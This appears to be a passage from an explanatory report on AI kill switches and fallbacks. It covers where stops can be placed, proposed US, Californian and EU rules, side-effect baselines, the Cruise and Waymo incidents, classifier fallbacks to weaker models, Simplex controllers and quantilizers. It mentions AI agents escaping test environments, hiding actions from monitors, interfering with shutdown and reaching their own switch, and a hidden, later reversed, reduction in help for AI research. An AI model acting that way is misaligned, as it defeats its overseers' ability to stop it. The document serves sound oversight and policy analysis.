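*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts possible stops into levels, from physical infrastructure to the software through which AI systems act. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organisation with technical control over the stop, which may not be the AI's developer. A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. On a network it might block one address or many, and in a data centre it might disconnect one chip or the whole building.

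The table compares five places for a stop.

| Place | Reach | Side effects | Independence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | One agent or task | Usually small | Low, because the stop may share a machine with the agent or need its cooperation |
| Provider's servers | Everyone who uses the provider's copies of the model | From one blocked account to the loss of a whole service | Moderate, but lower if agents can change the provider's systems |
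| Network | Every machine behind the blocked connection | Other services behind it also lose contact | Fairly high, but the model keeps running |
| Chips | Only chips with the necessary controls | Everything else on those chips stops | High, if the timer is in hardware that software can't change |
| Power | A room or a whole building | All the equipment there stops | High, but backup power can delay the stop |

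Software stops are the cheapest and most precise, but they can fail in ordinary ways. Carlucci and colleagues list a shutdown that waits for the agent's program to cooperate, background tasks that continue after the main program ends, and credentials that keep working after someone has withdrawn permission. The agent's program may also have moved to another machine, so the command goes to the wrong place. A language model helped draft these scenarios, and the researchers present them as candidates to check rather than observed failures, but each is familiar enough from ordinary computing to be worth checking.

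Stops further from the software depend less on the agent but affect more people. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that the sudden loss of a model could disrupt its customers' work overnight. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore advise officials to look for the least disruptive stop or combination of stops that would end the incident. To find it, they need to know where the incident comes from and who controls the relevant switch. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a criminal from misusing a commercial model, while stopping an agent that has left its test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader stops at once.

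In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that American officials could not cut an AI system's power both quickly and lawfully, and they describe cutting grid power as a weak backstop at best. They considered a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, the case in which they thought a power cut would be most wanted. Officials might have trouble locating the system, and the law on who may cut its power is uncertain. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown would be through the courts.

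That conclusion concerns a government acting against an unwilling company. An operator that controls its own building can switch off the generators as well as the grid supply.

### Chips that need permission to run

Nitzberg's proposal avoids some of these difficulties. Each data-centre chip would run only while it received a message from the authorities every minute. Because the timer would be in the chip, cutting the network would cause a stop instead of preventing one, and generators could not keep the chip running. No one would have to persuade a reluctant company to pull a plug, as long as the company could not remove the control from the chip.

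Watchdog timers and dead-man's switches are attractive mainly as a way to stop copies of a model that its developer cannot switch off directly. A trained AI model is a set of numbers called weights, stored in files, and anyone with the files and enough suitable hardware can run it. A company can switch off the copies on its own servers, but not those that somebody has stolen or that it has released for download. California's government acknowledged in a November 2026 report that models already on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

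If every data-centre chip needed permission to run, the authorities could stop a hidden copy of an AI system in any data centre without finding it. But they would have to withhold permission from all the chips, which would stop everything else running on them. To stop only the copy, they would need to know which chips were running it. Chips made before the requirement would keep working, as would personal devices outside the scheme.

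The source of the messages would also become a point of failure. With a one-minute timeout, a short outage there could stop every data centre in the scheme. An hour's timeout would tolerate most outages, but an agent taking ten actions a second could take 36,000 in that time. Several independent sources, any of which could keep the chips running, would make accidental stops rarer. But every source would then have to agree to a deliberate stop, and a thief could keep the chips running with just one stolen key.

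The messages would contain no information about what a chip was computing. Unless the authorities had some other way to detect a dangerous system, they would keep sending permission to the chips that ran it, and the timers would not shut those chips down.

### Who may order a stop

Companies already control the most practical stops but may hesitate to use them. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, told Hall that incentives do not favour using a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts operations and hurts a company's competitive position. It may also be unclear who is responsible for stopping a model. Carlucci and colleagues could identify, from the companies' published safety documents, an executive with authority to deploy a model internally before a full audit, but they found nobody named as responsible for pausing or restricting one. Companies may have assigned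 that role without publishing it, but outsiders can't check.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the federal government power to order AI systems stopped. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company behind them sells access to others and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering, suspend particular users and shut the model down.

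The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Interfering with a shutdown instruction also counts, as does a system hiding its actions from a monitor, so the Secretary would not always have to wait for serious harm before issuing an order. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

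An order of this kind is a manual switch. The bill does not itself require a timer or any other automatic trigger, and it gives companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The government could stop a system that remained dangerous for weeks, but the company would have to rely on its own safeguards in the first minute.

The bill was still in committee in mid-September 2026. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a related proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act. In November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described mandatory kill switches as proposals.

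California has moved in the same direction since Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required large developers to build a kill switch. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one, CalMatters reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order does not require companies to install anything, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

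The agencies' recommendations followed in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a system itself.

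UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials could order a shutdown only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect before any court reviewed it, although the company could seek a temporary injunction. Unlike the federal bill, the proposal would let officials act before an incident had occurred. The state does not currently have this power, and legislators cannot propose bills until they return on 7 December 2026.

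Colgan and colleagues object that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. California's recommendations partly address this objection. Al Bayan reports that, under them, companies would plan shutdowns with cloud providers, and independent bodies would regularly test the procedures. Proving that a stop works is a separate problem, but a plan agreed in advance should at least save time finding whoever controls the right switch.

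The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the decision to stop a system to the person supervising it. Providers of "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants, must design it so that a human overseer can halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. These duties were originally set to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses like hiring and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act also allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

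Britain's government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. A British switch could cut off access within Britain to the US-built systems the title refers to, but it could not stop them on American servers.

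## When stopping or handing over control is safe

A stop button of the kind the European Union's AI Act requires is useful only if the system can reach a safe state from whatever it is doing when someone presses the button. A chatbot can usually stop halfway through a sentence without harm, but a self-driving car on a motorway cannot safely stop steering.

### What counts as doing nothing

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses the example of a car on a motorway to argue that inaction is not always safe. At 108 km/h, a car covers 60 metres in two seconds. If its wheels stay straight on a bend with a radius of 500 metres, it drifts about 3.6 metres sideways in that time, roughly the width of a lane. Doing nothing is therefore an action whose consequences depend on when the system takes it. "Do nothing" is also ambiguous,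 because it could mean cutting the motor, holding the last steering angle or braking in the lane, which have different results.

Researchers met the same ambiguity when they tried to train AI agents to avoid side effects. One method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for changing the world more than its task requires:

total reward = r − β × d(s, s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state of the world, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets how much the difference matters. The designer has to choose the baseline, and the obvious choices all fail in some situations. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) showed this with objects on a conveyor belt.

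Suppose a vase is moving along a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. A starting-state baseline compares the world with how it was when the agent began, when the vase was intact. A broken vase therefore counts against the agent even if the agent never touched it, which gives the agent a reason to rescue the vase. The same incentive can cause harm. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, the belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi would change the world irreversibly, so the agent takes the plate away. Krakovna and colleagues call this fault interference.

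The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to take it. But suppose the agent's task is to lift the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the penalty continues for as long as the vase survives. The agent therefore lifts the vase off, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break, a fault called offsetting.

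The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. With this baseline, the agent is penalized once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. However, comparing only the current states misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, nothing breaks at that step, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. The solution is to simulate both worlds forward, assuming the agent does nothing more, and compare what happens in each.

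Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices with a simple learning agent in small grid worlds. Penalties based on the starting state produced interference, and penalties based on inaction produced offsetting. The stepwise baseline avoided both when they combined it with forward simulation and a suitable measure of deviation, such as how many states the agent's action had made harder to reach. They say avoiding these faults is a bare minimum for a safe and useful agent.

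The three baselines also correspond to three things an operator might do after stopping an AI agent that manages a company's servers.

| Baseline | Point of comparison | Fault on the conveyor belt | Similar fallback on the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Takes the customer's sushi | Restore an old backup, which also erases the staff's work since then |
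| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Puts the rescued vase back | Undo all the agent's changes, including its security repairs |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Misses delayed breakage, unless the designer adds forward simulation | Freeze at once, perhaps halfway through moving a database |

Undoing old changes is especially risky because other people may have made decisions that rely on them, as Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency*. But some undoing is desirable. Lindner and colleagues repeat an example of a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that could knock over a vase. The robot should close the door behind it, but the stepwise baseline penalizes it for the vase when it opens the door and does not reward it for closing the door. A fallback that freezes the robot on the doorstep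 has the same defect, because it leaves the door open.

Another possible benchmark is a world in which nobody deployed the agent. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses it to separate beneficial from detrimental performance. It is a sensible standard for deciding whether to deploy a system, but stopping the system later cannot restore that world. A hospital that has relied on an AI scheduler for two years may no longer employ anyone who can draw up the rota by hand. Switching the scheduler off could leave the hospital worse off than if it had never bought one.

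For tasks that need continuous control, Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy known to be safe, to use instead of inaction. They warn that this takes time and is not always feasible, and in 2021 they described it as an open problem. Companies that run driverless cars have had to try to design such policies.

### The Cruise accident

A driverless car's usual fallback is to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car operated by Cruise injured a pedestrian while trying to reach one. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the accident from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

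The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian ahead of them was crossing against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her at nearly 19 mph. Its front wheel ran over her, and less than two seconds after the impact it stopped with her underneath.

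The car stayed still for about a twentieth of a second. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. Her trapped body made one wheel slip, and the car responded by slowing down about six seconds after the impact. It stopped three seconds later. If it had not responded to the slip, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

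The investigators identified no hardware or software failure. The car had detected a collision and begun the manoeuvre its designers intended. Fail-safe defaults are attractive because they work without a correct diagnosis of the fault, but this one needed a diagnosis because pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them. A much cruder rule ended the dragging by stopping the car because it was not moving as it should, even though the software had not detected that a person was trapped.

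Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that a minimal risk condition need not minimise risk. The standard that defines the term isn't presented as a safety standard, and he calls the term "at best, a relative statement". A car may be safer at the kerb than in a traffic lane, but it has to move to get there. Koopman argues that it should locate every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it, before it moves.

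Koopman also argues that the car should have waited briefly for help. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. He suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for stopping and blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to automate the manoeuvre. If he is right, an effort to reduce traffic disruption made the car's response to a crash more dangerous.

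The human response went badly too. Cruise had a written plan for such incidents, but its staff did not follow it because it required too much manual work. There is no sign that the company or its contractors called the emergency services, which learned of the crash from a bystander. The response team first classified the crash as minor, and more than six hours passed before anyone stated clearly in its internal chat that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath.

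California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, after a dispute over whether the company had told regulators about the dragging. Koopman recommends assuming that the commissioned reports show Cruise in the best possible light. On that assumption, the mistakes described in the reports are more credible, but the reports may leave out others.

### The Waymo stoppage

Cruise's car moved when it should have waited for a human. Two years later, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, caused trouble in the same city by waiting too long.

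On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco's homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and many of their requests came at once. The remote staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for answers. According to Fortune (2025), some stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

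The county transportation authority's summary of a city hearing (SFCTA, 2026) reports more than 1,500 stalls and at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car in person. The cars delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the stalls lasted two minutes or more. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's line for first responders. The city's dispatchers called that line 31 times in all, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo eventually suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups.

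Remote workers at Waymo answer specific questions and do not drive the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That can be enough when cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked van in one street and a burst water main in another. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help with the same question at once. Engineers would call this a common-mode fault, and here it affected the fallback.

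Such a system can fall behind quickly. Suppose 20 workers answer requests from a city's cars and each request takes one worker one minute, so they can answer 20 a minute. If requests arrive at a rate of *a* per minute and the staff can answer only *b*, the queue after *t* minutes contains (*a* − *b*) × *t* cars. A car that joins at that point waits (*a* − *b*) × *t* / *b* minutes. The table gives the results after half an hour.

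| Requests per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for the latest car |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Few or none | Usually short |
| 22 | 60 | 3 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 40 | 600 | 30 minutes |

Even after requests fall from 30 a minute back to 15, the staff can shorten the queue by only five cars a minute, so a queue of 300 takes another hour to clear. Confusing scenes also take longer to judge. If each request took 90 seconds, the same 20 workers could answer only about 13 a minute, and the queue would grow even at the normal rate of 15.

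These figures are illustrative, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it had for the cars on the road. A real queue also can't grow forever, since a waiting car makes no new requests. But stalled robotaxis can block other robotaxis, as Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed in images of the blackout. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that staff may need to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. He speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays worse than a shortage of staff would alone.

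Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation requests. It gave its cars more information about power outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days. Waymo told the city that its cars had crossed the 7,000 dark signals without incident, which suggests that many of the checks were unnecessary, though humans had confirmed some of those crossings and it is unclear how the cars would have done alone.

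More staff would also help. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Missy Cummings of George Mason University calls for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman want companies to meet extra permit requirements as their fleets grow. Koopman calls the blackout a warning shot because an earthquake would have been worse.

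An earthquake could also break the connection between cars and staff, and then no number of workers would be enough. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), based on letters from seven companies, reports that several design their cars to reach a minimal risk condition if they can't communicate with remote staff in time. This assumes that the car can find a safe place to stop without help. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, so that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, doesn't count as having reached one.

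A remote worker's quick answer can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. Waymo says its cars can reject such advice, but this car did not.

### Handing over to a weaker model

AI companies can hand work to another model much faster than to a person. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model so capable in cybersecurity and biology that the company worried about criminals using it. Separate classifiers check for requests in those areas and for attempts at "distillation", which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and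 that it would tell users each time.

This is a fail-safe default with a classifier as its trigger and a weaker model as its fallback. A good fallback makes a sensitive trigger easier to tolerate, because users still get an answer after a false alarm, though a somewhat worse one. Anthropic deliberately made the trigger very broad and initially sent almost all biology questions to the older model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch.

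*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes some practical complications of the switch for software developers. Developers have to request the fallback with every call to Fable 5, or a flagged request comes back as a refusal. A flagged request is also refused if the older model is overloaded, so the arrangement fails closed. If a classifier intervenes partway through an answer, the older model continues from the unfinished text. If several agents are working together, only the one that made the flagged request moves to the older model.

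Anthropic initially hid one restriction from users. It wrote on page 13 of the system card, the technical document published with the model, that Fable 5 would give less effective help with requests aimed at developing the most advanced language models. According to Understanding AI, critics feared that the hidden restriction would distort academic tests of the model and make Anthropic's products hard to trust. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called it "appalling".

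Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them for weaknesses. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be ready sooner and could be narrower, with few false alarms. It apologised for making the wrong trade-off and switched to visible fallbacks for these requests too.

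The critics had a strong case on engineering grounds as well as on trust. Users who don't know that the system has switched to a fallback can't report a false alarm or ask for a second opinion, and they may rely on a poor answer because they think it is the model's best work. Waymo's stalled cars were at least easy to notice. But Anthropic had a real reason for secrecy, since visible fallbacks give attackers more information.

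On 7 August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules for what to flag, consulted experts on them and retrained the classifier. Users could now get Fable 5's help with everyday health questions, such as what a blood test means. Requests in fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, and its *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes such interventions as a major complaint among developers.

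The 85% reduction in fallbacks means the safeguard inconveniences users less, but it doesn't show how well the safeguard protects anyone, since a classifier that flagged nothing would reduce fallbacks by 100%. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate. The size of the reduction suggests that most of the original biology fallbacks involved harmless questions, as Anthropic had expected when it chose such a broad trigger.

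All these triggers screen for misuse by users. They detect dangerous subjects and attempts to copy the model, not signs that the model is pursuing its own aims. A misaligned model might happen to trigger the cybersecurity classifier if it tried to break into another computer. But if it quietly deleted records during an ordinary office task, the classifiers would have no dangerous subject to flag.

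### Keeping a replacement ready

The same arrangement could protect against a misaligned model if it had a different trigger. Under this proposal, an older, weaker model would be kept ready to take over when a monitor flags the main model itself as suspect. The older model has a longer record of use and can do less harm. Vermeer described a commercial reluctance to use a kill switch, which would be weaker if the older model kept the service running.

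Some features that suit misuse would have to change if the danger came from the model itself. Moving only the agent that received a harmful request makes sense for misuse, but when the model is the danger, every copy is suspect and all of them should stop together. The replacement also shouldn't continue from the suspect model's unfinished work, which might contain hidden errors or instructions. It would need an earlier checkpoint that somebody had reason to trust, and restoring one brings back the problem of erasing other people's work.

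The fallback model may also lack the capacity to take over. At launch, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved the older model. If all sessions moved to it at once, the fallback traffic would be more than 20 times as large, and a company without spare servers would face a queue like Waymo's. Such a move is plausible, since Anthropic has already had to suspend access to Fable 5 temporarily and apologise to customers for the disruption.

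A weaker model may also be unable to do the job. It can probably answer most customers' questions, but it might not understand a large program that the stronger model has spent weeks rewriting. The problem may grow as companies give their best models work that no earlier model could do. Operators could limit it by regularly giving the weaker model some of the real work and checking that it can handle it. The theory of trusted controllers concerns how far a cautious substitute can guarantee safety.

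### Putting fallbacks in order

Since any one fallback can fail, a designer can arrange several in a fixed order, sometimes called a fallback ladder. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe one for robots that have run out of actions their safety rules allow:

1. The robot brakes to a safe stop.
2. If that fails, it reverses along its recent path to the last position where it had a permitted action.
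3. It searches again for a permitted action, with more options and a shorter planning horizon.
4. It asks a human to take control.

The early steps are quick and need little understanding of the situation, and the human comes last because humans respond slowly. Zhong and colleagues check the braking manoeuvre in advance for every state they expect the robot to operate in. But their guarantee depends on an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings, and they exclude hazards in the sensors' blind spots. Even a hazard in a camera's view may go unrecognised, as the pedestrian under the Cruise car did. Reversing could have injured her, just as pulling forward did.

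The right order therefore depends on what has gone wrong. After a collision, a car should stay where it is until somebody has checked around and under it. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, it should ask for help. If nobody answers within, say, 30 seconds, it could treat the junction as a four-way stop or leave for a safe parking place, provided it can see that the way is clear. A handover needs a time limit and a further fallback, because otherwise the system's behaviour when nobody answers is unplanned.

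For an AI agent on a company's servers, the gateway might first block irreversible actions while a separate program completes or reverses the step in progress. A weaker model could then take over with only the permissions needed to keep the service running. If it couldn't do so, the gateway would call a named engineer, and if the engineer didn't respond within ten minutes, the gateway would shut the service down in a planned sequence. If there is strong evidence of immediate danger, the gateway should go straight to the shutdown. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes a simpler series of fallbacks already in use. Claude Opus 5.5 hands certain cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and if Opus 4.8's own safeguards also block the request, the user has to change it to get an answer.

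Human takeover needs practice under realistic conditions. Koopman recommends regular crisis exercises, and the reports on Cruise mention no such training. An exercise with one stranded car would not have revealed Waymo's problem. A useful test would have a large part of the fleet request help at the same time, with the phone lines busy and some of the staff missing. Smith wants local officials to join the planning, since they know the streets and their emergency crews have to deal with the obstructions. KQED reports that a California law requires robotaxi companies, from July 2026, to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds.

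Operators should also report how often the fallback acts. Zhong and colleagues insist on publishing this figure alongside the collision rate, because a robot that stays safe only by repeatedly stopping is not useful. The figure also shows how much human or substitute capacity a surge in fallbacks might require. All seven driverless-car companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff intervene, so regulators cannot judge whether those staff could handle another blackout.

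Bricken and colleagues warn developers that logs will be wrong if they record the model a program requested instead of the one that answered, which would make fallback counts inaccurate. An operator can also reduce fallbacks just by making the trigger less sensitive, so a falling rate is good news only if the operator shows that the trigger still catches known dangerous cases.

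## Falling back to a cautious policy

A human or a weaker model that takes over from an AI system may be unable to keep the situation safe. For some physical machines, engineers can prove in advance that the fallback will work, provided it takes over in time. Researchers have looked for similar guarantees for learning systems, and their theorems show fairly precisely what these would require.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

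The usual design for machines is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller can take over from a complex one that engineers cannot verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs. A programmer has proved that the slow one always works but cannot prove the same of the fast one. The computer runs the fast program first, lets it rearrange the items but not alter them, and checks the result, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list.

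Sha's example from aviation is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses the simpler control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary one can handle. The complex part of such a system can also be a person, such as a pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

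A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, so a Simplex system checks the state the command would lead to. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. The recoverable region consists of the admissible states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that the system uses the boundary of this region as the condition for switching to the fallback.

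For a car heading towards a wall, the fallback might be full braking. At speed v and braking deceleration b, the car needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. A car 30 metres from the wall at that speed is still in an admissible state, since it hasn't hit anything, but the state is no longer recoverable because full braking can't stop the car in time.

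The switch must therefore act while the car is still inside the region, and it needs a margin because it checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks ten times a second and the complex controller can accelerate the car at 3 metres per second squared. A car moving at 20 metres per second could then travel 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second before the next check. It would need another 41.2 metres to stop, so the switch has to start braking once the wall is less than about 43.2 metres away.

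This guarantee does not depend on what the complex controller is trying to do. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that engineers can use any unverified controller as long as the system stays inside the region. In principle, Simplex therefore protects against strategic failures as well as random ones, so even a controller that chose its commands to hit the wall would not reach it.

The guarantee depends on the engineers' model of the car. On a wet road that halved the braking force, the car would need 80 metres to stop, so switching at 43.2 metres would be much too late. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change a system's dynamics in this way and defeat the original design. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the software that switches between them. A capable AI system with access to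 its own switch would violate that condition.

### Why nobody has computed the region for a general-purpose AI

To find the car's recoverable region, an engineer needs a few numbers that describe its state, an equation for how they change, a definition of harm, and a fallback with predictable effects. Nobody has computed a recoverable region for a general-purpose AI, and none of these is available for an AI agent with access to a company's servers and email. The agent's state includes the contents of every machine it can reach, what it has told people, and what they will do about it. No equation predicts how all this will change, and people disagree about which outcomes count as harm.

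Even a machine's safe region is hard to describe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) concludes that this difficulty still limits how well engineers can design the switch to a fallback. Restrictive approximations make the system switch earlier than it needs to, and more exact calculations may take too long on a small onboard computer.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. It relies on checks during operation instead, so the backup can itself be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks provably avoided collisions between F-16 aircraft even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. But checking a command still requires predicting where the aircraft will go, and no comparable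 prediction is available for the effects of sending an email.

A company can still work out small parts of the region. If it keeps tested backups of a database for 30 days and the agent can't alter them, a deletion is recoverable during that time. A leaked password is not recoverable in the same sense, because anyone who has learned it still knows it after the agent is stopped.

### Quantilizers

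Without a map of the safe states, a designer can try to keep the system's behaviour close to a base policy that people already trust. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as choosing at random from the top few per cent of a base policy's actions, ranked by how well they are expected to achieve the goal. The base policy might reflect how likely a human is to take each action.

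Suppose an agent has to speed up a slow server, and its base policy consists of 100 plans that engineers are equally likely to choose. One plan would lose customer data and cost £10,000, but the agent's scoring rule measures only speed. An engineer who picks at random has an expected loss of £100. If the harmful plan is also the fastest, an agent that always picks the highest-scoring plan will lose £10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the ten fastest plans, so its expected loss is £1,000, ten times the engineer's. If the harmful plan is not among the ten fastest, the quantilizer never picks it.

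The general bound has a short proof. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that a quantilizer takes any action a with a probability of at most D(a)/q, where D(a) is the base policy's probability of taking it. If c(a) is the harm that a does, and it is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a),

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking a. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, only that the base policy does little harm on average. A smaller q makes the agent more effective by the measure it is given but weakens the bound.

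The bound also weakens if the base policy has even a small chance of disaster. The table shows the highest chance of disaster per decision that the bound allows.

| Base policy's chance of disaster | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | No limit |

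Repeated decisions make this worse. If engineers cause a disaster once in a million decisions, they have about a 1% chance of causing at least one over 10,000 decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could have a 63% chance. The problem is worse when many small choices combine into one harmful plan. With q = 0.1 at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions could become ten billion times as likely as under the base policy. A designer can avoid that by ranking whole plans instead of single steps, and *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the mathematics to multi-step policies.

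The guarantee also depends on what the scoring rule overlooks. Carey found that it holds if the score overlooks harms, but not if the score can also overlook unlimited benefits. For example, engineers might make some serious mistakes but have careful habits that outweigh them, so their record looks acceptable on average. A quantilizer that scores only speed might keep the mistakes and drop the careful habits, in which case plain imitation of the engineers has the better guarantee. *When to use quantilization* justifies relying on demonstrations on the grounds that teachers may forget to mention some failures but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

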